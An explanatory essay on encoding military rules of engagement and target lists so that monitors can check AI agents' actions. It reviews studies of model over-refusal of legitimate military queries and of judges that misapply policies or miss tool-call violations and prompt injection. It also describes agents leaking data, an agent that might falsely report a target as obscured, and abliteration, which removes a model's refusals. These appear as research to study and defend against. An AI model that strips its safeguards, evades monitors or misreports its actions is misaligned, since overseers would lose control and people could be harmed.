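# Machine-checkable rules of engagement and target authorizations as the standard for AI monitors

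## Rules of engagement, target authorizations and monitors

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a competent authority stating when, where, how and against whom military units may use force. According to the textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement*, they first appeared during the Korean War and initially made little sense to soldiers. Armed forces now use them together with mission orders, which assign a particular task to a particular unit, and target authorizations. A target authorization is the approval, by someone empowered to give it, to produce a stated effect on a stated target.

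Officers write rules of engagement and target authorizations for other people to read. Some researchers now propose writing parts of them for software too, because militaries are preparing to use AI agents. An agent here is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools or equipment without a person approving each one. A monitor is a separate component that examines an agent's proposed or completed actions and allows, refuses or escalates them. Under the proposal, the monitor would check actions against the rules and authorizations themselves instead of a general notion of dangerous behaviour.

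An invented strike order shows the difference. It directs an agent flying a drone to destroy one radar site, number 14 on the approved target list, inside a named area between 02:00 and 04:00, and to send its imagery to the brigade's intelligence cell. A colonel authorized to approve such strikes has signed it. During the mission, the agent proposes releasing a weapon on site 14 at 02:40. It also proposes copying the imagery of the site to an outside server that the order does not mention.

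A harm-based check tests whether an action looks dangerous or damaging, regardless of what was ordered. Refusal benchmarks, which count how often a model declines a request, mostly use the same standard. The weapon release will wreck equipment and may kill the radar's crew, so it scores near the maximum. The file transfer is small and resembles thousands that office software makes every day, so it scores low. The monitor therefore blocks the strike the colonel ordered and allows the transfer nobody approved. Raising the threshold enough to allow the strike would still allow the transfer. A rule against suspicious transfers would help, but it needs a list of approved recipients, and a monitor that uses such a list is no longer judging by harm alone.

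An authorization check tests whether an action falls within the encoded authorization in force at the time. The encoded authorization is the part of an order, target list or rule set that someone has written in a form a program can evaluate. A monitor's verdict is its result for one action. The verdict for the strike is "authorised" because it matches the encoded authorization on target, effect, area, time and approving officer, while the verdict for the transfer is "not authorised" because the recipient does not match.

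The second action looks ordinary because the agent needed access to the imagery to do its job. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of civilian software agents, distinguishes access from authority with the example that access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel somebody else's meeting. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) goes further and calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". Its evidence includes a 14-day exercise in which six agents with shell access complied with unauthorized parties and leaked social security numbers after a tester changed a single verb. The claim goes too far, because an authorization layer can block the transfer but doesn't explain why the agent attempted it, and an agent that keeps trying is a separate problem.

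Training the agent better does not remove the need for the order either. *ScopeJudge* (2026) tests monitors for AI agents that carry out authorised hacking. It observes that training against a written policy works for general norms, such as never stealing credentials, but cannot encode the scope of a task that arrives only with the request. Training cannot encode a target list issued on the night of a strike for the same reason. *ScopeJudge* uses a learned monitor that infers the scope from the user's request. A strike order is easier to check formally than such a request, since a staff has to write down the target, the effect and the time before the flight.

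### How law, rules and orders stack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds all parties in war and limits what their rules of engagement can permit. According to the US field manual reproduced in *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* (2019), different rules can apply to conflicts with states and conflicts with armed groups, and commanders without guidance should follow the rules for wars between states.

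Rules of engagement (ROE) operate within the law and usually permit less than it does. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) lists policy, operational and legal purposes for them. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion, or to avoid provoking an opponent into a wider fight. It may restrict a unit on a training deployment to self-defence so that the deployment does not turn into combat. The law need not require any of these limits, and the handbook notes that ROE may be stricter than the law. The unofficial *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) describes ROE as "a mix of military and political policy requirements" that must stay within legal parameters.

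A mission order then authorizes particular acts within both. Its approvals come from targeting, the staff process by which a force selects objects and decides what to do to them. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argued that understanding what human control over autonomous weapons means should start with targeting, because people exercise control there, or ought to. On this view, a target authorization is a written record of human control, and a monitor that enforces it applies a decision people have already made.

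The layers do not nest quite this neatly. The *Operational Law Handbook* explains that under the US standing rules, a unit commander always keeps the right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, regardless of mission limits. If an enemy battery fires on the brigade, the brigade may return fire even if the battery is on no target list. Silence in the rules is also ambiguous. US commanders may generally use any weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, unless a restriction is in place, but certain weapons and tactics require permission from a combatant commander, the defense secretary or the president. A program that treats every silence as permission, or every silence as prohibition, would therefore misstate some of the rules.

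Because the layers are separate, an act can satisfy one and fail another. Suppose the drone passes a second working enemy radar that is two kilometres from site 14 and not on the list. Destroying it would probably be lawful but would still be unauthorised.

An attack can also be authorised on paper and still be unlawful. Once the proper US authority declares a force hostile, US units may attack its members based on their status alone, but not those who are surrendering or who are out of the fight because of wounds or sickness. An order to attack the garrison at site 14 could therefore match in every field (place, time, unit, effect) an hour after the garrison had surrendered, when opening fire would be unlawful. Ney (2020), the Pentagon's general counsel at the time, wrote in *Brief Overview of the Law of War* that soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, and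 that they should not read an order as implicitly authorising a violation where another reading is reasonably available. A human reader would apply the second instruction and conclude that the colonel never meant the order to cover soldiers who had surrendered. A program that compares fields would not take this step unless somebody built it in.

### Harmful, unlawful and unauthorised

A monitor could be built to check whether an act is harmful, whether it is lawful, or whether someone authorised it. The answers can differ even in a scenario as limited as the radar strike.

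| Act | Apparent harm | Lawful? | Within the encoded authorization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy site 14 at 02:40 | High | Yes, if the facts behind the order still hold | Yes |
| Copy the imagery to an outside server | Low | Depends on secrecy law more than on the law of armed conflict | No |
| Destroy the second radar | High | Probably | No |
| Fire on the garrison after it surrenders, under an order to attack it | High | No | Yes, on a literal match |
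| Return fire at a battery attacking the brigade | High | Yes, if the response is proportionate | Not in the target list, though ROE preserve self-defence |

Lawfulness is the hardest of the three standards to automate, though it seems the natural choice. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, names three obstacles for a machine that must follow the laws of war: the rules are of many different kinds, their wording changes meaning with context, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation at once. People also find it hard to turn the law into instructions. Carswell, writing on the operative language of ROE, observes that treaty and customary law are hard to turn into coherent operational guidance, and that armed forces and humanitarian organisations read the same law from different perspectives.

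Whether someone authorized the act is a narrower question. It is attractive partly because lawyers have already done some of the legal work. Ney tells servicemembers to follow their ROE because reviewers have checked the rules for consistency with the law of war. An authorization check relies on that review without repeating it, so it can miss changes made since the review. If a lawyer cleared site 14 on Monday as a radar with a crew, and medics have taken over the building by Wednesday, the entry on the list is still the same.

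A verdict of "authorised" does not establish whether the order was lawful or wise, or whether the colonel had been misled. The check also cannot detect failures to act, since an agent that quietly declines to strike, or falsely reports the target as obscured, may never propose an action outside the order. Nor does it detect the agent's reasons. If the agent prefers one approach route for purposes of its own, and the order permits that route, the check passes it. These are reasons to run other checks beside this one, possibly including a harm-based check, because a person should review an authorised strike that is far more destructive than the order's author could have expected.

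### Where a check sits and what it needs

A monitor can check an action before it happens or in an audit afterwards. A monitor that checks beforehand sits between the agent and its equipment. *AIRGuard* (2026), a guard of this kind for civilian agents, requires the task and the policy to justify both the target and the expected effect of any action with outside effects. The agent can use information it encounters during the task, but not as permission to act. If the drone's agent receives a message naming a new recipient for the imagery, the recipient stays unapproved until someone with authority changes the order. *AIRGuard* escalates requests that the authority on file does not cover.

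The only advantage of checking early is that the monitor can prevent a violation, but it then has perhaps seconds to decide and must rely on whatever the sensors show. Time also passes between the monitor's verdict and the action's effect. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes ZTAC, a system that addresses this gap in software. ZTAC identifies the exact object an operation will touch before it decides, then verifies at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object. With a weapon, the gap is longer and there are fewer chances to check again.

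An audit can use strike footage, later intelligence and the full sequence of actions, including patterns that no single action reveals, but it cannot restore a destroyed building or undo the leak of a file. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States (2019) said that such technology could, among other benefits, make possible violations easier to investigate and report. That depends on the system keeping records good enough for an investigation.

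The check needs the same three inputs whether it runs early or late. The first is the version of the encoded authorization now in force. The second is a faithful record of the action, such as the weapon, coordinates and time of a strike, or the file and destination address of a transfer. The weapon-control software and the network are better sources for this record than the agent's own description, since a faulty or deceptive agent could describe the outside server as the intelligence cell. The third is facts about the world that neither the authorization nor the record contains, such as whether the object at those coordinates is still a radar and whether anyone has surrendered.

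*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a paper on the boundary between an AI system's decision and its execution, lists ways an approval can go stale, involving all three inputs. A new policy version may replace the old one, or the approval may cover an earlier object instead of the final one. The action may be altered after the check, the evidence may expire, or the situation may change. Any of these can make a correct verdict wrong even when the checking program works properly.

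Sometimes an input is missing. For example, cloud may hide the site so that nobody can confirm the radar is still there. The monitor should then return "undetermined" and pass the action to a person. How often this happens matters a great deal, because if the monitor escalates every strike, the force loses the speed it adopted the agent for.

### From human-set rules to machine-run rules

The idea that weapons must operate within rules set by people predates today's AI agents. In August 2018, before a meeting in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, Britain released a working paper on human control. Britain wrote that the people operating a new weapon must be able to follow "human-set ROE and targeting policies" when they use it, C4ISRNET reported, and cited existing weapons as examples. Defences against rockets and mortars fire too fast for a person to approve each shot, so people set the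 engagement parameters beforehand. Guided missiles steer themselves to a target beyond the launching crew's sight but cannot arbitrarily change the parameters of the attack after launch. Kelsey Atherton, who wrote the C4ISRNET article, called this a "human-in-the-code" model and warned that a coding error might one day count as a war crime.

The British sentence put the duty of compliance on operators. As reported, it asked for a design that leaves them able to comply, which is a weaker requirement than having the machine test its own actions against the rules. At the same talks, the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) started from "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and openly accepted weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions".

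British wording has since changed, and a 2022 policy document requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Campaigners at UNA-UK objected that British policy left out human control over how long and over what area a system operates, which are two of the easiest limits to encode. In June 2026 Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported that defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. However, the armed forces minister told the Financial Times, in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, that Britain would stick to its strict rules. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, also envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

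If people approve fewer individual acts, more of their control has to come from what they wrote beforehand. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy explains that ROE can specify where and for which tasks operators may use an AI system, set time checks, name the commander who must approve a given action, and require referral up the chain of command when something unforeseen happens. Vestner's rules are still written for commanders and operators.

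*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes writing ROE, targeting directives and mission plans as executable clauses, which a legal officer would review and which would run before the system acts. For some classes of engagement, several designated officers would each hold a separate legal interlock. Force could go ahead only if every interlock returned "allow", so one compromised component could not authorise it. The design has no combat record. The paper's example mission plan is for a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

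*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) is a smaller and more concrete attempt, with ten written rules of engagement for a language model that helps run a checkpoint. One rule reproduces the stack in a line: "Operator instructions cannot override safety or ROE constraints." Another bars pursuit beyond the checkpoint perimeter without authorization, which a program can test with a map and a flag that records authorization. The first rule forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. In the US standing rules, hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, and deciding whether force is imminent requires assessing all the facts and circumstances known at the time.

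## Tests of models that judge military requests by apparent harm

Commercial language models already apply a rough harm-based check, because their developers train them to refuse requests that look dangerous. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how this training affects legitimate military requests. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the main question set in one and none of the questions in the other, probably because the researchers chose and framed the questions differently.

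### Questions written by veterans

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work at EdgeRunner AI, which builds military language models and so has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models serve soldiers badly. Their main test set has 221 queries that US Army veterans wrote without AI help. The lead writer had spent 20 years in special forces. The veterans looked for questions that soldiers often ask but that a model would probably refuse. Because the queries were chosen to be difficult, the refusal rates don't measure how often models would refuse a soldier's everyday queries.

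The researchers added two synthetic sets. The first contains 1,500 variations on the veterans' queries, written by three language models. Every tested model refused these less often than the originals, but models that refused more of the originals also tended to refuse more of the variations (the correlation was above 0.9). The second contains 1,047 questions across 62 topics, such as drone swarm coordination, written by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The paper describes these as legitimate queries too, but the prompt that produced them asked for requests that an aligned assistant "should *refuse*", so a refusal on this set is not clearly a mistake. When tested, gpt-oss-120b refused 98.9% of its own questions.

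To score a response, a program first searches it for words that often accompany a refusal. If it finds one, a second model, the judge, checks whether the response refuses, deflects (by changing the subject or staying very general) or claims to lack information. Blank responses are counted separately because a filter outside the model probably caused them. Selected results on the veterans' queries show how widely the models vary.

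| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 0.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 0.2% | 83.3% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 21.3% | 69.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 0% | 98.2% | 0% |
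| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 0.3% | 96.7% | 0% |

DeepSeek R1 had the lowest refusal rate of the public models and Nova 2 Lite the highest. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often with reasoning, so extra thinking does not necessarily help a model recognise a legitimate request. EdgeRunner made its 20B model by tuning gpt-oss-20b on military material, but the refusal rate barely changed from the original's 97.0%.

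The company's remedy was abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it refuses less. Researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and subtract its average internal activation on the harmless ones from its average on the harmful ones. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction *r* associated with refusal. For each weight matrix *W* that writes to the model's running internal state, the edit substitutes *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*, which removes the part of the output along *r*. Software searches for the best edit strength in each layer.

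One version of the edited EdgeRunner 20B answered 69.5% of the veterans' queries, up from 3.0%, and its scores on other military tasks fell by 2% on average. Another version answered 93.1%, but its scores on those tasks fell by 14.3% on average, and by 24% on questions about maintaining the C-130 transport aircraft. FitzGerald and colleagues consider losses of that size unacceptable, and recommend redoing a military model's later training without the safety data that teaches it to refuse.

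### Questions about doctrine

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know the rules. Researchers at Virginia Tech took clauses from the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps teaching material on ROE and the US military's Joint Ethics Regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned the clauses into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. The questions cover twelve categories, including proportionality, positive identification and hostile intent, mission-specific ROE constraints, the treatment of detainees, neutrality and accurate reporting. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage and the attacker takes feasible precautions.

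The benchmark's false refusal rate is the share of these valid questions that a model declines to answer. The 21 models tested gave 33 refusals in almost 11,000 responses. Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest rate, with nine refusals (1.7%), followed by DeepSeek R1 with seven (1.3%), LLaMA 3 8B and Claude 4.5 Haiku with six each (1.1%), Claude 3.5 Haiku with three (0.6%) and LLaMA 4 17B with two (0.4%). The other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, refused none of the questions.

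The design of the test helps explain the low refusal rate. The researchers screened the questions to avoid violence, so that filters for sensitive keywords would not cause refusals. Picking a multiple-choice answer is also a smaller commitment than explaining how to do something. Some of the 33 refusals may not be real ones, since the test counted any answer that did not map to A, B or C as a refusal.

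Despite the screening, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused questions about weapons control status, the instruction that sets how freely a unit may fire. According to Johns and colleagues, terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to activate the models' violence filters, which then overrode the ROE supplied in the prompt. This interpretation rests on very few cases, because the two models together refused only nine questions across all categories. Overriding the ROE in this way would still be a serious fault in a monitor, because almost every strike order would contain such words.

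Wrong answers were much more common than refusals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had the highest average accuracy, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B had the lowest, at 81.1%. Even the best models got about one question in twenty wrong, although the questions were written to have a single clear answer. Johns and colleagues recommend a separate compliance checker that would test a model's outputs against doctrine and pass uncertain cases to a person.

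### Judges that react to the subject matter

The most relevant finding for monitors comes from the EdgeRunner paper's account of its method. Before adding the word search, FitzGerald and colleagues tried scoring responses with a judge model alone. The judge was meant to classify only whether a response answered the question, but it marked many complete answers as refusals or deflections. Typically, the unsafe content triggered the judge's own safety behaviour, and it misapplied its instructions and recorded a refusal.

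The judge had to answer a factual question about a piece of text, not decide whether anything was harmful, yet the subject of the text distorted its answer. Whether a strike on radar site 14 matches the colonel's order is also a factual question. A monitor that uses a similar model might report a mismatch only because the proposed action is violent, and such errors would always favour blocking authorised force.

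The paper is evidence that the error occurs, but it does not report how often. With the word search in place, three judge models agreed with each other in 98.6% to 99.4% of cases. This agreement does not show that their judgments were accurate, and the paper leaves a comparison with human labels to future work. The word list is very broad and includes "safe", "legal" and "danger", which a full answer about explosives could easily contain. Some complete answers therefore probably still went to the judge, and the published refusal rates may be somewhat too high.

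Two other studies report related problems with using models as judges. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of model safety in African languages, reports that the safety-first design of many models can make them less suitable for judging responses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models refuse, used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, and five times the provider's content filter returned a refusal instead of an annotation. A missing verdict is easier for a monitor to handle than a wrong one, because the monitor can treat it as "undetermined".

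### Telling a model what is authorised

Stating the authorization in the prompt can increase refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization, for example by stating that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Among prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorization and 28.7% of those that did not.

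Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when a request was sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. The researchers therefore reworded refused prompts to remove the authorization statement, and report that the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Rerunning refused prompts would produce some drop by chance, so the true effect may be smaller. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. This association is partly justified, since anyone can claim to have permission. A monitor that receives a signed order through its own channel does not have to rely on the requester's claim, but a language model inside that monitor might still react to the wording.

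A judge may also ignore the policy it is supposed to apply. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models with altered definitions of safety. One definition treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the altered definitions should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. The judges were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, which suggests that they mostly applied the boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training.

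In a further test, only ball sports counted as unsafe. Most judges applied this rule easily, but the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of items wrong when the material was harmful by ordinary standards but unrelated to sport. A judge reviewing an authorised strike is in much the same position, because the action looks terrible but the governing rule permits it.

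The judges followed the same altered definitions more than twice as well, though still imperfectly, when the researchers removed the idea of safety from the task and told them to sort prompts into class 1 and class 2. A military monitor could likewise ask its model whether the target, place and time match an entry in the order, and never whether the strike is safe. Where the order is precise enough, ordinary code can compare these fields and avoid the problem entirely. Alloula and colleagues also warn that more adaptable judges are more vulnerable to incorrect information. In a military system, such a judge might follow a forged order as readily as a real one.

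### Refusing a question and stopping an action

Refusal rates measure what a model writes, but an agent acts through tool calls, the structured commands that operate software or equipment, and a model can refuse a request in text while still making the harmful call. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the veterans' queries, but in *Mind the GAP* (2026), under prompts that encouraged tool use, it made a forbidden tool call in 79.3% of the cases where its text refused the request. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduced the effect in open-weight models, where 33.6% of the harmful calls that went through came with a refusal in the same turn. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found that chat refusals are a poor guide to safety in tool calls. All three papers tested models acting as agents, so they do not show how well a model would review another agent's actions.

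*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) comes closer to a monitor's job. It used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, to judge the actions of civilian agents. On a curated set of violations, the classifier caught 85% and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to redirect an agent, it caught only 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. The paper's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly cover breaches of an agent's policy. Similarly, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges detect explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Such judges would probably miss the drone's unapproved file transfer.

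Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and developers can change how readily a model refuses between versions, so the exact percentages should not guide a choice of model today. There is stronger evidence that judges tend to react to violent or sensitive content, because several groups found this with different models and tasks.

### The case for keeping both checks

An authorization check cannot catch mistakes in the order it enforces. Suppose a clerk swaps two digits in the coordinates of site 14, and the entry now points to a school. The strike matches the encoded authorization, so the check passes it. A harm-based check that examines the drone's imagery might catch the error because it does not rely on the order. It might also flag firing on the garrison after the surrender.

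There is some evidence that models can recognise unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts seeking violations of humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts. The paper calls this ability fragile and says it may not hold under adversarial pressure, in long exchanges or at high autonomy. The prompts also asked openly for something unlawful, which a request with a mistyped coordinate would not do.

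A high refusal rate on unlawful requests is useful only if the model refuses lawful ones much less often. The EdgeRunner results allow a loose comparison. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% of the veterans' queries and 76.8% of the synthetic questions meant to be refused, while GPT 5.2 refused 95.2% and 89.7%, respectively. Many of the synthetic questions are unrealistic, so these rates do not measure legal judgment. But an officer could infer almost nothing from a GPT 5.2 refusal about whether a request was legitimate.

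Models may also defer to rules they shouldn't follow. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. If models treat military orders the same way, a monitor built on such a model might let an unlawful order stand.

These weaknesses favour using the harm-based check to call in a person rather than to block actions itself. It would examine actions that the authorization check had already passed, and could never override a refusal, however harmless the action looked. It could be given the order's permission to destroy a radar, so that it does not raise an alarm about the destruction itself. But it should identify what is at the aim point from the imagery, because taking the target's identity from the order too would repeat the clerk's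 mistake.

Abliteration strengthens the case for a separate check. It raised EdgeRunner 20B's answer rate to 69.5% on the veterans' queries, but also from 4.3% to 76.0% on the synthetic questions generated to be refused. A force that removes refusals from its agents this way may also remove their objections to unlawful orders, and would then need another component to supply those objections.

The main drawback is false alarms, whose number depends on both the check's error rate and how rare real violations are. If every strike raises an alarm, officers will soon approve strikes without looking at the alarms. The harm-based check is therefore worth keeping only if it raises no alarm for most ordinary authorised strikes. Neither FitzGerald and colleagues nor Johns and colleagues measured how often it would flag such strikes, because they tested models on questions rather than proposed strikes.

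## What orders, target lists and rules of engagement contain

A program can compare a proposed strike with a commander's order only if somebody has recorded the order as separate fields, such as a target number, an area and a time. Military staffs already do this for much of an authorization, because many units and computer systems must work from the same lists and plans. They usually write the rest, including the reasons for a strike and most of the conditions on it, in ordinary sentences.

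Armed forces generally classify the ROE for a real operation at the same level as the operation order, as Cole and colleagues note in the Sanremo handbook. The public evidence therefore consists mostly of teaching texts, instructions released under freedom of information law, and older editions of doctrine.

### Numbered rules with blanks

Serving officers from Britain, Canada and Australia and a retired US Navy captain drafted the Sanremo handbook (Cole and colleagues) so that people from different countries could train with one unclassified text. It is available in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Bosnian, Hungarian and Thai. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *2024 Provisional Program ROE* (2024) still listed it as preparatory reading for officers. The US Naval War College's law journal has published a similar drafting guide, the *Newport Rules of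 Engagement Handbook*.

Most of the Sanremo handbook is a menu of rules, grouped by subjects such as targeting in armed conflict or air operations. Each group contains numbered series of lettered rules. Series 52 covers aerial reconnaissance. Rule 52A prohibits it over a specified area, 52C prohibits it below a specified altitude, and 52F permits it without restriction. The word "SPECIFY" marks each blank that the staff must fill before issuing the rule. Once the staff has entered an altitude and an area in rule 52C, a program can check a drone's recorded position against it.

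Other blanks can be filled with any text. Rule 25L permits deadly force to prevent specified persons from escaping in specified circumstances. One staff might specify the circumstances as a place and a time, while another might write a paragraph about how dangerous the prisoners are. Both versions would be Rule 25L, but a program could evaluate only the place and time.

A force attacking radar site 14 would need several of these rules. Rule 20C permits deadly force to accomplish the mission, and 30A permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives within a specified area. A rule from Series 31 would specify how the force must identify its target. Rule 31C lists thirteen means of identification, including thermal imaging, intercepted signals and the origin and behaviour of a track. The staff decides how many of these it requires, or in what combination. None of these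 rules would mention site 14, because ROE do not assign missions. A monitor therefore has to check each action against both the mission order and the ROE.

The monitor also needs a default for actions that the ROE do not address. The handbook generally takes a restrictive approach, in which commanders must assume that they have no authority for such actions beyond self-defence. However, direct fire needs no specific rule, and neither does indirect fire if somebody can observe its impact. Unobserved indirect fire does need one. Ships and aircraft may also use their ordinary rights of navigation and overflight unless a rule restricts them. An encoder would have to record a default for each kind of activity, and a different set of defaults for the more permissive American rules.

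Software could check some of the rules before the operation begins. Every set of Sanremo rules must include one from each of the series on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons. A mission that goes beyond self-defence also needs a rule from Series 20, and an armed conflict requires rules on military objectives and neutrals. Software could easily detect a missing series. It could also test whether a subordinate commander has loosened a rule, which the handbook forbids, if the blanks in the rule are filled with numbers or map boundaries. The test would be much harder if they are filled with paragraphs describing circumstances.

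A higher commander may also retain a rule, which means no one can use it until that commander activates it. The activation may apply to a single case or to a specified period, area or mission. A monitor cannot determine from the text of a retained rule whether the rule is currently active, so it needs the activation too.

### How forces request and authorise rules

The Sanremo handbook provides formats for three messages. A commander requests rules in a ROEREQ, a higher authority approves them in a ROEAUTH, and a ROEIMP puts them into effect for the forces below. NATO uses similar messages, and its member governments authorise the rules through the North Atlantic Council. NATO does not publish its full catalogue of rules, so the Sanremo formats are a more accessible guide to the process.

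The type of message and the time it takes effect both matter. Suppose the brigade sends a ROEREQ at 01:00 for permission to attack outside its area, and the permission takes effect at 02:30. A strike outside the area at 02:10 is unauthorised, even though the request was already in the system and a superior later approved it. A monitor could easily mistake the strike for an authorised one if it searches message traffic for relevant text instead of reading each message's type and effective time.

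Countries in a coalition may also add their own restrictions, so the same strike, proposed at the same moment, could be allowed for one country's drone and refused for another's. The handbook suggests summarising each partner's ROE in a matrix.

The American equivalent is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), an instruction classified as secret. Enclosures A to K contain the standing ROE. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* reproduces unclassified extracts and describes the 2005 version as current at the time of printing. The public text mainly explains self-defence and declared hostile forces, while many of the measures for particular missions remain classified. It is therefore useful for studying the American definition of hostile intent, which depends on judgment, but is a poor basis for estimating how many American rules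 a program could check.

### Lists of targets and protected places

US forces keep separate lists of what they may attack, what they may attack only within limits, and what they may not attack. The most detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Its cover pages limit distribution, but the Pentagon has since released it in its freedom of information reading room. A later edition has replaced it, so current procedures may differ.

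The joint target list contains valid military targets. The restricted target list contains valid targets that commanders have restricted for political, environmental, intelligence or other reasons. A commander might, for example, allow forces to jam a communications tower but not destroy it, because intelligence officers are listening to it. Each restricted entry gives the target's identity, the restrictions on effects, the command that nominated it, the rationale, and the authority that can approve an attack and its effects. Such an entry is already very close to an encoded authorization. Only the rationale clearly has to be prose, though the restrictions on effects may need some too.

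The no-strike list covers protected places and objects, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and dams. Each entry must have at least a country code, an identification number, a record status, a category code, a name, a location and the method used to derive the coordinates. The category codes identify specific types of object, such as hospitals (43410), mosques (77612) and concrete dams (43910). A staff can produce a first draft of the list by querying a database for these codes, then add or remove entries as the operation requires.

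The identification number is often a basic encyclopedia (BE) number, which US intelligence assigns to an installation. A BE number alone may not identify a target. If a clinic stands inside an enemy base, the base belongs on the joint target list and the clinic on the no-strike list, but both may have the same BE number. The category code and an additional code called an O-suffix distinguish them, and usually the name does too. A monitor that compared only BE numbers could allow a strike on the clinic because the base was an approved target.

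A program can also misread a building that has lost its protection. If enemy fighters turn a school into a weapons store, the staff adds a second database record with a hostile category code and leaves the original school code in place. A program that stops at the first record might find either a school or a weapons store, depending on the order of the records. The command must take the building off the no-strike list before it can approve a strike. For a hospital, the law also requires a warning before protection ends, with a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases. A category code does not record whether anyone gave that warning.

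The Joint Chiefs of Staff require commands to compare the lists whenever one of them changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency also checks protected entries for database errors, such as names that do not match their numbers. Planners can overlay the no-strike list on a map in battle management software, but some coalition units are not connected to the central database and may receive updates by e-mail or through a website. A drone that loaded its list before take-off could be using one that is hours out of date. The monitor should check the list's version as well as its contents, and may have to return "undetermined" if the copy is too old.

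Countries and manuals also treat the lists differently. The Sanremo model targeting checklist by Cole and colleagues prohibits attacks on anything on a no-strike or restricted target list. Under the American instruction, forces may attack a restricted target within the limits set for it if the right authority approves. Software written from the Sanremo checklist would therefore block some properly authorised American strikes.

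### Site 14 from nomination to tasking

Target lists come out of a longer process, which American doctrine describes in Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*. In the last public edition, from 2018, the process is a cycle that starts with the commander's objectives. It continues through target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision and the mission, and ends with an assessment of the results. If the invented strike were an American joint operation, Site 14 would go through the cycle roughly as follows.

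An analyst finds the radar in satellite imagery and opens an electronic target folder with the radar's BE number, coordinates, function and importance to the enemy's air defences. When a unit nominates the radar for development, the radar joins a list of candidate targets. At this stage the record shows only that somebody thinks the site could be worth attacking.

In vetting, analysts from other organisations test the intelligence. They consider whether the site really is a radar, whether the coordinates are right and whether it matters to the enemy as much as stated in the folder. Their findings go into the folder. Validation then tests whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of armed conflict and the ROE. A validated site goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted list if it needs special limits.

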